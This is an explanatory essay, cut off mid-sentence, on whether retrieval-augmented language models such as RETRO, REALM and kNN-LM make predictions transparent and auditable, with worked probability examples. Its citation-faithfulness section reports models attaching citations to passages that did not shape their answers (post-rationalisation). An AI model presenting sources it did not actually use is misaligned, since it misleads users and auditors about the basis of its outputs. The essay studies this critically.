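# Does retrieving training examples from an external memory make model predictions more transparent and auditable?

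## The claim, and what would make it true

A retrieval-augmented language model draws on what it learned in training, as an ordinary language model does, but it also looks up passages in a stored body of text while it writes. In some designs, those passages come from the same collection the model was trained on. Researchers built the first influential systems of this kind around 2020, and assistants that search the web before answering have since made the approach familiar to the public. Developers mostly wanted better performance from smaller models and a cheaper way to add new information than retraining. They have also argued that if a prediction rests on passages anyone can read, people should be able to see where it came from and correct it by changing the passages.

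### What the weights hold

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word, given the tokens so far. After "The capital of Norway is", a good model gives "Oslo" a high probability. To write a paragraph, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

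Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers (often billions) that a neural network learns in training. A training program runs the network on a very large body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

Much factual knowledge ends up in the weights this way. Drexler (2022), in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, gives telephone numbers and the first 824 digits of pi as examples of what large models had absorbed. But a reader can't look up the 824th digit in the network, let alone the web page it came from, because each training sentence changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other sentences change the same weights again. Statistical methods can estimate which training texts mattered for an output, but a reader can't tell by inspecting the weights. *REALM* (2020), an early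 paper on retrieval by Guu and colleagues, starts from the problem that knowledge is only implicit in the parameters. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) makes the same complaint and adds that storage in weights makes updates expensive and provenance, the origin of a piece of information, hard to trace.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval adds an external memory, a searchable store of text outside the weights. Developers first cut the text into passages. They run each passage through a neural network that turns it into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and they store the vector alongside the text. The embedding network places passages of similar content near one another. At prediction time the system embeds the current input q in the same way and looks for the stored passages r whose vectors lie closest, for instance by the squared distance

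d(q, r) = ‖E(q) − E(r)‖²

where E is the embedding network. The stored items with the smallest distances are the neighbours of the input, and the text that the search returns with them makes up the retrieved passages. (Some systems match keywords instead, or as well.)

The model then has to do something with the result. The simplest method pastes the passages in front of the question, so that the network processes both together. Other designs feed the passages into the network through separate internal connections, or leave the network alone and blend its probabilities with a second set computed from the neighbours. When the network itself processes the passages, each step of the prediction becomes

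p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, R; θ)

with R for the retrieved passages. The weights θ are still in the formula. Retrieval gives the network a readable input, and the network that processes this input is as unreadable as before. How far retrieval makes predictions transparent therefore depends on how much of the work R does and how much θ does.

### The claim in its authors' words

The best-known statement of the claim is about RETRO, a DeepMind model that retrieves from its own training corpus as it generates text. In a passage on privacy, safety and fairness in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) write that samples from large models are difficult to interpret, and that retrieval helps because "one can directly visualise or modify the neighbours that are being used". They say the sample texts printed beside the retrieved passages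 show that retrieval makes models "more factual and interpretable by providing more transparent outputs". In DeepMind's online announcement of 8 December 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues write that RETRO "increases the interpretability of model predictions" and offers a route for direct interventions through the database.

The claim is that people can see the basis of a prediction and can change it. Describing the neighbours as "used" also assumes that the network's output depends on them. The system certainly gives the neighbours to the network, but displaying them does not show whether they affect its output.

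Borgeaud and colleagues describe drawbacks in the same part of the paper. A model with access to its whole training set while it runs can copy private text directly, which makes the privacy problem worse, although operators can delete the text from the memory. Operators can also filter out passages that turn out to elicit toxic or biased outputs. But the paper warns that the selection of passages can itself introduce bias, and it calls for further work on this.

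*REALM* made an earlier version of the claim, with the stated aim of capturing knowledge "in a more modular and interpretable way" by having the model consult documents from a corpus such as Wikipedia. Drexler extended the idea to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Drexler argued that relying on external, interpretable stores should help corrigibility, meaning a system's openness to correction by people. If concepts and rules have separate, readable representations, changing what a system acts on becomes something like editing a list of statements.

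The post presents RETRO and REALM as precursors, but Drexler proposes stores of "quasilinguistic neural representations", graphs whose nodes carry embeddings instead of words. Drexler concedes that these could be opaque. In the worst plausible case, a person could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but little more. The post therefore supports the general hope for external stores, but it is weak evidence for the specific claim about readable passages.

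A commenter on Drexler's post raised an objection that also applies to plain-text memories. If developers force a system to keep its knowledge in simple, readable pieces, and it can still do everything an unconstrained system could, then the complicated, unreadable processing probably still happens in the unconstrained parts. Drexler replied that a system's design affects where its knowledge sits. He argued that components with only the resources their own tasks need will leave general knowledge in the shared store, and that their opaque skills will complement that store without replacing it. Both arguments are about what training will tend to produce, and only measurements on particular systems can decide between them.

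### Transparency and auditability

Transparency and auditability are different properties, though designers and commentators often conflate them. A prediction is transparent if a person can see what it is based on. It is auditable if someone who neither built nor operates the system can check afterwards what it was based on. A system can be transparent without being auditable. If an assistant shows its sources on screen but keeps no log, its user can see what an answer is based on, but an investigator can't check this a month later.

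An audit needs a record of the passages as the model received them, the versions of the memory and the model, and the output. Some results from the past two years show why each item is necessary.

The search step is easy to reproduce if someone keeps the memory. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that five runs on a fixed index returned identical results for every type of search index tested, including approximate ones that trade accuracy for speed. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for systems that search first and then write.) Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested what happens when the memory changes. They held the model, prompt and search method constant, enlarged a memory of web pages from one segment to seven, and asked the system the same 400 questions twice at each size. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage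 points, but on 40 of the questions the system consistently gave one answer with the small memory and a different one with the large memory. One answer changed from *The Devastator* to *The Executor*, which is a different ship. An auditor who reran such a question on the current memory would get a different prediction from the one the original user saw.

Keeping the memory is still not enough. When Ning and Li sent the same question with the same passages twice, the two answers differed in substance about 11% of the time, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In live web search, the operator may have no fixed memory to keep. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search over Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the answers were similar. For such systems, a later rerun cannot replace a log made at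 the time.

### Support and influence

An auditor who has the complete record also needs to know what to look for in it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use the word "attribution" for two unrelated things.

One is support, which they call corroborative attribution. A source supports an output if it gives evidence that the output is true. The strictest test is whether the words of the output appear in the source, and a looser one is whether the output follows logically from the source. Support depends only on the two texts, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

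The other is influence, or contributive attribution. A source influences an output if the output would have been different, or less likely, without it. Worledge and colleagues define this for training data by comparing the model with one trained on everything except that source. Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model trained without some document answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the original answer, because the vaguer figure does not support it. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because only the wording has changed.

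For a retrieved passage the same comparison is much cheaper. Nobody has to retrain anything. The auditor takes one passage r out of the set R, runs the model again and compares the probability of the output y given the input x:

influence of r = log p(y | x, R; θ) − log p(y | x, R without r; θ)

This is a real advantage of retrieval over plain weights, and it exists only if someone actually runs the comparison.

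A retrieved page can support an answer without influencing it. Suppose someone asks an assistant at what temperature water boils at sea level. The search returns a page from a cookery book that gives 100 °C, and the assistant answers 100 °C and shows the page beneath its answer. Without the page, the assistant would still answer 100 °C, because its training text contained this fact many thousands of times. It might give the same answer even if the page were changed to read 90 °C. The page had no influence, and the user had no way of telling. If the question had been about a village library's opening hours, the display would have looked the same, but the page would have been the true basis of the answer, because the model's weights would probably have held nothing useful.

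Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, build this distinction into a definition. A citation is faithful if the cited passage was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The cookery book fails the last condition. They call this failure post-rationalisation, which means that the model arrives at an answer without the passage and then attaches a citation that fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. The output alone is not enough to identify them, because a post-rationalised citation can look exactly like a faithful one.

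Earlier research on explaining neural networks draws a similar distinction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They consider a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than no explanation. Two of their warnings apply directly to retrieval. The first is that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The second is that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Many researchers had regarded attention,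 the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its input, as interpretable by design, until experiments cast doubt on that view. A display of retrieved passages can lead people to make the same assumption.

### Five conditions

The claim for retrieval holds for a given system to the extent that the system meets five conditions.

1. Visibility: a person can read the items that the search returned for the prediction.
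2. Dependence: the prediction would have been different, or less likely, without those items.
3. Coverage: little that mattered to the prediction came from anywhere else, above all from the weights.
4. Explanation: a person can tell from the items why the model made this prediction.
5. Editing: a change to the memory changes predictions in the way the editor expects, and leaves unrelated predictions alone.

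All five are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which tasks.

Visibility is by far the easiest of the five to provide, since the system already has the passages and only needs to print them. It guarantees none of the others. Dependence can fail because a network may learn to ignore what the search returns if early searches return irrelevant documents, and the passages would still be just as visible. *REALM* had to guard against this in training.

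The usual way to test whether a prediction depends on a passage is to remove the passage and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers who study explanations call the resulting drop in the prediction's probability "comprehensiveness". But this test can miss dependence. If three passages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes nothing, although removing all three might change the answer completely. Wallat and colleagues, who propose altering the cited passage as a test, allow for a similar problem. A model that did use the passage may fall back on other evidence or on its weights and give the same answer. An unchanged answer is therefore reason to suspect, but not proof, that the model did not use the passage.

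Coverage is harder to test than dependence. The corresponding measure, "sufficiency", is whether the prediction stays the same when only its supposed basis is kept. But nobody can run the network without its weights, because it also needs them to process the retrieved passages. Researchers therefore have to test coverage indirectly. One way is value substitution, which replaces a fact in the passages with a false one and checks whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the passages had more influence than the weights on that point. Another way is to train a model so that the facts never enter its weights.

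Explanation can fail even when dependence and coverage hold. Ten passages about otters make it unsurprising that the next sentence is about otters, but they don't show why it is about their teeth rather than their tails. They also don't show why the search returned these ten, since another neural network computed the distances. A fair test, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe for explanations in general, is to give people the input and the explanation without the model and ask them to predict the output. If the passages explain the prediction, people who have read them should do better than people who have not.

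Displaying passages is perhaps most misleading about editing, because correcting a displayed passage looks simple but may leave other copies of the same statement in the memory or in the weights. Drexler observes in one footnote that external stores and weights can represent overlapping content, and in another that a network can absorb a store's content in training and then rely on it without consulting the store. Editing the store would not affect such a network. When an edit does change the prediction, that is good evidence that the model depends on the store for that fact, and much better evidence than a page of matching text.

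### Whose text is in the memory

The memory can hold the model's own training data, as in RETRO, or different documents, such as a company's manuals or this morning's news. *REALM* tested both arrangements.

When the memory is the training data, a passage can affect a prediction through retrieval, which people can see, and also through the weights, where its influence is hidden. This makes coverage hard to establish, because deleting a passage from the memory removes only its effect through retrieval. The search returns training examples that resemble the current input, but different examples may have done the most to shape the relevant weights. Finding those requires the other counterfactual, which is how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without them. A retrieved training example is therefore a candidate source for the output, but its retrieval doesn't show that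 it caused the output.

A model can get the contents of documents it never saw in training only through retrieval. If an answer contains a figure that appears nowhere except in a manual written last week, the figure almost certainly came from the manual. This makes it easier to show that an answer depends on the retrieved text, and edits to that text are more likely to change the answer. But the passages contain no information about the training data, so they can't be used to investigate copying or bias in the weights, questions that a training-data memory at least helps to raise. Assistants that search the public web fall between the two cases, because many of the pages they retrieve were probably in their training data, and outsiders can seldom find out which.

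## Predicting from the nearest training examples: deep nearest-neighbour classifiers and kNN-LM

Predictions should be easiest to trace when a system computes them directly from stored training examples. The oldest method of this kind, k-nearest neighbours, needs no neural network. To classify a new item, the program finds the k stored examples closest to it and picks the most common label among them. Anyone who wants to know why it chose that label can inspect those k examples. The method's weakness is its measure of distance, since two photographs of the same animal may have almost no pixels in common. Researchers have therefore tried keeping the stored examples but using a neural network to measure the distances.

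### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use the nearest training examples to classify images. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new vector. Normally the last layer converts its vector into a probability for each class. Papernot and McDaniel train the network as usual but replace this last step. They run every training image through the trained network and store each layer's vectors. They then run each new image through the same layers and find, at each one, the 75 training images whose vectors are closest.

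It then counts labels. For an image x and a candidate label j, the "nonconformity" is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers (neighbours at that layer whose label is not j)

A low count means that the training data support j. To judge how low is low enough, the program compares the count with those of a calibration set, several hundred labelled images that played no part in training:

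p_j(x) = (calibration images with a count of α(x, j) or more) / (all calibration images)

The program predicts the label with the highest p_j, and Papernot and McDaniel call that value the credibility of the prediction. Suppose a handwritten digit has 300 neighbours across a network's four layers, and 290 of them are sevens. The label "7" has a nonconformity of 10, because 10 neighbours have other labels. If 450 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the program predicts "7" with a credibility of 0.60. If the neighbours were an even mix of ones, fours and sevens, each of those labels would have a nonconformity of 200. Hardly any calibration image would have a nonconformity that high, so the credibility would be close to zero.

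The change barely affected accuracy. The modified classifier scored 99.1% on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for the ordinary network, and did slightly better than the ordinary network on house numbers and traffic signs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, credibility fell, as it should, to an average of 6%, while the ordinary network still gave its top digit an average probability of 33%. They also looked for test images where the neighbours strongly supported a label other than the official one. In the examples they show, the official label was wrong or doubtful.

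The neighbours also looked informative to people. Earlier researchers had found that ResNet, an image network, classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and they saw this as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten closest training images in the basketball class. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, and the ball was often in the air near the top of the picture, as the football was in the photograph. They guessed that the ball influenced the prediction and cropped it out. The prediction changed to "racket", and the ten neighbours became white tennis players, dressed in white on green lawns.

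The cropping is better evidence than the neighbours. The first ten images were consistent with a prediction based on the ball, skin colour or the position of the arms, and Papernot and McDaniel accept that their result doesn't rule out the bias. They also searched only within the class that ResNet had predicted, so the neighbours would have been basketball players whatever the reason for the prediction. They didn't test whether people who saw the neighbours could predict what the network would do, as user studies of example-based explanations try to.

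Since the network computes the distances, someone who can alter the input can also alter the list of nearest examples. Papernot and McDaniel tested an attacker who knew the training set and made small changes to an image until its first-layer vector resembled that of an image from another class. This changed the prediction for about 20% of handwritten digits and 70% of house numbers, although many of the altered images looked ambiguous to people too.

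### The same method on text

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to six text classification tasks. Accuracy again hardly changed. But on two of the tasks, SST and SNLI, they found no neighbours that a person could interpret. In SST the network classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in SNLI it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They report this finding in a single sentence, with no examples or user study, so it is weak evidence. It still matters here because language models work on text, and the encouraging examples came from images.

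The likely reason is that a network learns only the similarities that help with its task. Training on film reviews teaches it to separate praise from criticism, whatever the film is about. A sentence praising an actress in a thriller can therefore get a similar vector to one praising the photography in a war documentary. A reader comparing the two will see only that both are favourable, which the label already showed. Image networks also discard irrelevant detail, but the ResNet vectors evidently kept colours, poses and backgrounds, and people can take in ten pictures at a glance.

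Sometimes a retrieved example resembles the input in a way a reader would not look for. Wallace and colleagues found that their SNLI network relied on shortcuts. Whenever the word "nobody" appeared in the second sentence of a pair labelled as a contradiction, it was the most important word for the prediction. Two pairs about different scenes could be close in the network's vector space because both contain such a word, and a reader comparing the scenes would miss the connection.

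The neighbours' labels held useful information about the prediction even though their text did not, but a program had to extract it by counting the labels. Wallace and colleagues removed the words of a review one at a time and measured how far the share of neighbours with the predicted label dropped. In sentences of about 20 words, this picked out 3.65 important words on average, compared with 5.79 when they used the network's own probability. In their examples, it left out many irrelevant words.

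### How kNN-LM predicts a token

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of a few classes. Its training text needs no labels, because each token is the correct answer for the text before it. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Through Memorization*, used this to build kNN-LM, which adds a nearest-neighbour search to a trained language model without further training. They mention interpretability as the motive of earlier work on images, but their own aim was better prediction, and the readable list of neighbours was a by-product.

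To build the external memory, the language model processes a collection of text once more. At every position, the program stores a pair consisting of a key, which is the vector the network computes for the text so far, and a value, which is the next token. If a training article contains "including Bizet's Carmen", one pair has a key for the text up to and including "Bizet's" and the value "Carmen". The main experiments used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, so the memory held 103 million pairs.

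To predict the next token after some text x, the network computes its ordinary probabilities, p_LM, and also a vector f(x). The search returns the 1,024 pairs whose keys kᵢ lie closest to f(x). Each pair gets a weight that shrinks quickly with its squared distance dᵢ, and the program adds up the weights of pairs that have the same value:

p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours with value y / Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours

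A token that no neighbour carries gets zero. The program then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Developers choose it by trying several values on a sample of text, and the original design uses the same value for every prediction.

The formula makes a prediction's dependence on the neighbours much easier to establish than in systems that paste passages into the input. The network can't learn to ignore the neighbours, because the formula adds them after the network has finished computing. Anyone with the record can calculate exactly how much probability each stored example added.

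### A worked example

Suppose the search returns three neighbours at squared distances 1, 2 and 3, with the tokens A, A and B. Their weights before scaling are

exp(−1) = 0.368, exp(−2) = 0.135, exp(−3) = 0.050

which add up to 0.553. The memory therefore gives A a probability of (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.553 = 0.91 and B a probability of 0.09. Suppose the network alone gives A 0.20 and B 0.60, and divides the rest among other tokens. With λ = 0.25, the mixture is

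A: 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.38

B: 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.47

If the program outputs the most probable token, it outputs B, although the neighbours strongly favour A. The memory supplied 0.0225 of B's 0.47 probability, or about 5%. The network supplied the other 95%, and the list of neighbours gives no information about that part.

A reader shown the closest training example beside the output will see an instance of A, even though that example made the output less likely. If the operator deletes the example and nothing takes its place, the memory's probability for A drops to 0.73, and B's final probability rises from 0.47 to 0.52.

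With λ = 0.5 the same neighbours and the same network give a different answer:

A: 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.555

B: 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.345

Now the program outputs A, and 82% of A's probability comes from the listed examples. The output changes at a λ of about 0.33. An audit record for kNN-LM therefore has to include λ and the network's own probabilities as well as the neighbours, because the same list of neighbours could accompany a prediction that relies almost wholly on the memory or one that hardly uses it. With all three, an auditor can report what share of each token's probability came from readable text.

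### The original results

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, the standard score for language models, which rises when a model gives low probability to the tokens that come next. A model with a perplexity of 20 does as well as one that picks from 20 equally likely tokens each time. On the WikiText-103 test set, the memory lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the memory contained only text that the network had already trained on. Adding a second memory, of the earlier part of the document being predicted, lowered perplexity to 15.79, a record at the time.

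The best λ in this setting was 0.25, so three quarters of the weight stayed with the network. The memory mattered more when it held text the network had not been trained on. A network trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 with a memory of other books and a best λ of 0.65. The best λ also rose as the memory grew. Developers choose λ for accuracy, and here the most accurate setting relied less on the readable memory when that memory was the network's own training data.

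The paper's printed examples show the method at its clearest. One test sentence, about the New Zealand rugby team that toured Britain in 1888–89, breaks off after "a significant impact on the". The correct next word is "development". The network gave it a probability of 0.124 and the memory gave it 0.998, almost all from one training sentence about the same team and the same captain. At λ = 0.25 the final probability is 0.34, and about 73% of it comes from that one sentence, which is a more precise attribution than most methods for explaining neural networks can provide.

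In another example, the test sentence describes a mushroom, *Mycena maculata*, and the next word is "develops". The top neighbour is a sentence about a morel, a different fungus, which "at maturity" also "develops" something. This neighbour influenced the prediction without supporting it, since a statement about morels is no evidence about *Mycena maculata*. Such cases are normal in this design because the prediction uses only the next token of a retrieved passage, and the rest of the passage affects only the distance. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to much the same next words. Their keys capture this kind of similarity, which need not involve the same facts.

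They chose these examples because the memory did much better than the network on them, so the examples show what the method can do but not how often it does it.

### Why the same text helps twice

The memory improves predictions even though the network has already trained on every passage in it, perhaps because the memory preserves details that the network did not retain. Khandelwal and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by training a network until it could reproduce the whole training set, then mixing its predictions with those of the original network. Adding this network, which stored the text in its weights, reduced perplexity by only 0.1, while adding the external memory reduced it by 1.9.

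Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested which parts of kNN-LM account for its improvement. The keys come from a slightly earlier point in the network than the vector that produces p_LM, so the search uses a different representation of the same text. To measure how much this alone contributed, they replaced the stored examples with a small trained table of one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The table recovered about 55% of the improvement without retrieving any training examples.

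This weakens the inference that the system predicted better because the retrieved text supplied information the network lacked, although the list of neighbours is still accurate. In a running kNN-LM, the listed examples produce p_kNN, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The rest of the improvement does seem to need a large memory. When Xu and colleagues kept only part of the store, perplexity got steadily worse, and adding more trained vectors per token did not close the gap.

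Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search works better than exact search. Approximate search saves time by comparing compressed vectors and skipping most of the memory, so it misses some of the true nearest neighbours. With the original settings, perplexity was 19.17 with approximate search and 19.74 with exact search, and some of the difference remained after they retuned the system. They suspect that exact search fits the training data too closely. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a search that doesn't always return the closest training examples, so an auditor should log what the search returned instead of recomputing the neighbours exactly.

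Leakage, the presence of test material or near copies of it in the memory, accounts for much of the improvement on Wikipedia. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, removed from the memory every run of eight or more words that also appeared in the evaluation text, along with the words around it. This raised the perplexity of kNN-LM from 16.12 to 18.05, compared with 18.65 for the network alone, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. Wikipedia contains a lot of repeated text, and one of the examples in the original kNN-LM paper is a sentence about the Gallipoli campaign that appears almost word for word in the training set. The same filtering removed only about 15% of the gain on a collection of books, which have less text in common.

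When a retrieved neighbour is a near copy, it clearly shows where a sentence came from, but that gives little reason to expect equally clear neighbours elsewhere. The neighbours that Drozdov and colleagues print from the filtered book collection often match in phrasing. For example, a sentence by Thoreau about floating down a historic stream retrieves one about small boats on a majestic stream, from a book about Canadian public figures.

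### When to trust the neighbours

A fixed λ gives the memory the same weight whether its closest entry is a near copy or only vaguely similar. Drozdov and colleagues let λ depend on how similar the closest neighbour was. They sorted the predictions in a validation set into 32 groups by this similarity and chose the best λ for each group. Test perplexity fell from 16.12 to 15.50. The displayed neighbours should also be less misleading, since they now count for most when they are close. Because λ varies, an auditor needs its value for every token.

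Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found that the memory improved the prediction of only 42% of test tokens. The average score still improved because large gains on these tokens outweighed small losses on the others. The gain disappeared when the system wrote its own continuations. Three professional English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations, and they chose the text from the model without the memory 51% of the time.

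Wang and colleagues offer a second reason for this. As the generated text grew longer, the probabilities from the memory spread over more tokens, and did so faster than the network's own. Perplexity tests always search the memory with human-written text, but a system in use searches with its own output. The further that output gets from human text, the less clearly its neighbours indicate the next token. The rugby example may therefore give too favourable a picture of what users would see beside a long generated answer.

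Khandelwal and colleagues concluded from their examples that the memory helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, a memory of Wikipedia text and sorted the test tokens by how often each occurred in that text. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times, the memory gave the correct token a lower average probability than the network did. The difference was largest below 1,000 occurrences.

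The token "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times in the memory. Where it was the correct next token, the network gave it an average probability of 0.32 and the memory gave it 0.03. In about half of these cases, none of the 1,024 neighbours had it as a value. In one sentence about the history of FreeBSD, the three closest neighbours had the values "the", "Perl" and "a". Nishida and colleagues attribute the failure to the keys of rare tokens, which are scattered among the keys of other tokens and are distorted more by the compression that makes the search practical.

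When no neighbour carries the correct token, that token's p_kNN is zero and all of its probability comes from the network. If the system still outputs it, as it often will when the network is confident, every neighbour displayed carries a different token. Rare names and technical terms are also what a reader is most likely to want to check. However, GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, so this experiment did not use the model's own training text, and Nishida and colleagues leave that case to future work. Drozdov and colleagues did use the model's own training text and found improvements for every part of speech, including proper nouns, but they did not separate rare words from common ones.

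### Questions that need more than one passage

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added kNN-LM memories to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on 22 datasets. One memory contained general text and the other mathematics textbooks, and each lowered perplexity on text of its own kind. The memories helped somewhat with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, but they hurt performance on most tasks that require reasoning, usually slightly. One of the larger losses was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the general memory lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 14.8% to 12.1%. These models are small by current standards, and Geng and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently.

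Poor search was only part of the problem. In one experiment they put the test questions and their answers into the memory, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, rose from 24% to 46%, so on more than half of the questions the output still did not follow the correct example.

A readable memory makes some errors easier to diagnose than they would be in an ordinary language model. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the plain model correctly answered Tesco, but the version with a memory answered Asda. Its neighbours included a news story in which the words "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda". A reader can see at once that the search matched a phrase resembling the question, in a passage that did not identify the largest chain.

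In another case the list of neighbours explains almost nothing. The question asked for the total number of instruments in a group of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The plain model correctly answered 11, and kNN-LM answered 10. The neighbours were passages from mathematical texts about delivery routes, task schedules and computer passwords, each of which continued with a number. They show why a number came next and where the "10" could have come from. No passage in the memory could have shown the counting, because each question needs its own count. The neighbours would have been just as uninformative if kNN-LM had answered 11.

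### What stays hidden

kNN-LM is the clearest case of prediction from training examples, since one of its two terms is an explicit sum over them. RETRO, by contrast, passes the retrieved text through the network, and its output doesn't divide into a readable part and an unreadable part. Yet even in kNN-LM, training data affects a prediction by two routes that the list of neighbours leaves out.

When the memory holds the model's own training data, one route by which those examples still affect predictions is hidden in the model's weights. In kNN-LM, this influence enters through p_LM, which decided the outcome in the worked example.

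Training examples also affect predictions through the keys. The network computes every key and every query, so its training determines which examples count as close. Suppose a training set contains many articles that use "supermarket giant" and "largest supermarket" interchangeably. These articles could train the network to represent the two phrases similarly, and so lead it to retrieve the Asda story, without appearing among the neighbours. This influence remains even at λ = 1, when the output comes entirely from stored tokens, because an opaque network still determines which tokens are retrieved.

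The same two routes limit editing. An operator who deletes a stored pair can calculate exactly how p_kNN changes, but p_LM and the remaining keys stay the same. Correcting a stored passage takes more work than deleting it, because each key represents all the text before it. If the operator changes one word, the program has to recompute the keys for the words that follow it in the passage.

There is also a lot to read, since a 100-token paragraph with 1,024 neighbours per token has 102,400 retrieved contexts. A few neighbours often hold most of the weight, as in the rugby example, but in the mushroom example the closest neighbour had only 3%. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues, eight neighbours per token kept about two thirds of the perplexity gain that 1,024 gave, so a developer who cared more about inspection than about the rest of the gain could choose the shorter list.

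### Attributing single tokens

kNN-LM stores one entry per token, so it suits questions about a single word, such as where a date in an answer came from. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts its memory for this purpose. The store holds the documents that a user supplied with the question instead of training data. As in kNN-LM, each key represents the words before a token. After a language model has answered, the method takes a token of the answer and looks for the stored tokens that best account for it.

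It scores them with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A token's score measures how much adding it to a subset of the stored tokens helps a nearest-neighbour predictor produce the word in the answer, averaged over every possible subset. For most models this would take far too long to compute, since the number of subsets doubles with each token, but nearest-neighbour predictors have a shortcut that gives the exact result.

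Xiao and colleagues' method picked the right passage for 92.5% of Llama 3's examples on QuoteSum, a dataset in which people have marked the passage that each key phrase came from. A method that compares the model's internal vectors was right for 83.9%. These labels mostly test support, because they record where the information is, not what the model used. Xiao and colleagues also tested influence by removing the highest-scoring sentences from news articles and measuring how much less likely the model's summary became. Their method did better on this test than the comparison of internal vectors. ContextCite, which learns how the model responds when parts of the text are missing, did better than their method once it had 64 trials to learn from.

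The gap is understandable because the Shapley scores describe a nearest-neighbour predictor that stands in for the language model that wrote the answer. A high score shows that this predictor could have predicted the word from that text. To learn whether the language model depended on the text, an auditor still has to remove it and run the model again.

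## RETRO: retrieving from the training corpus during generation

kNN-LM stores a vector for every token in its memory, which limits how large the memory can be. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that their own version of it would need 15 terabytes for the four billion tokens of Wikipedia. They wanted a memory several hundred times that size, so they designed RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) to store and search for passages instead of single tokens. RETRO's index of Wikipedia takes up 215 gigabytes. The change also gives readers a few passages to inspect instead of a thousand contexts for every word.

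### How RETRO uses a retrieved passage

RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. To build the memory, a program runs each chunk of the corpus through BERT, a language model from 2018, and averages BERT's token vectors to get one embedding per chunk. BERT is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while RETRO trains, so the program computes the embeddings only once.

Each entry in the memory holds a chunk and its continuation, the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. In a test on a small RETRO model, the continuations alone gave 56% of the improvement from retrieval, while the matching chunks alone gave 22%. A display that showed readers only the matching chunks would therefore omit the text that contributed more to the improvement.

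RETRO generates its first chunk without retrieval. At the end of each chunk, the program embeds the text RETRO has just read or generated, finds the stored chunks with the closest embeddings (the "neighbours"), and passes them and their continuations to the network for use in the next chunk. During training, the program supplied two neighbours per chunk and skipped any from the document being predicted, since their continuations could have contained the answer.

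The neighbours first go through an encoder, a small network of two layers that turns each of a neighbour's 128 tokens into a vector. The encoder also takes in the main network's vectors for the current chunk, so the same passage gets different vectors in different contexts. The main network then reads the encoded neighbours through "chunked cross-attention". At about every third layer, the vector h of the token that the network is working on goes through this calculation:

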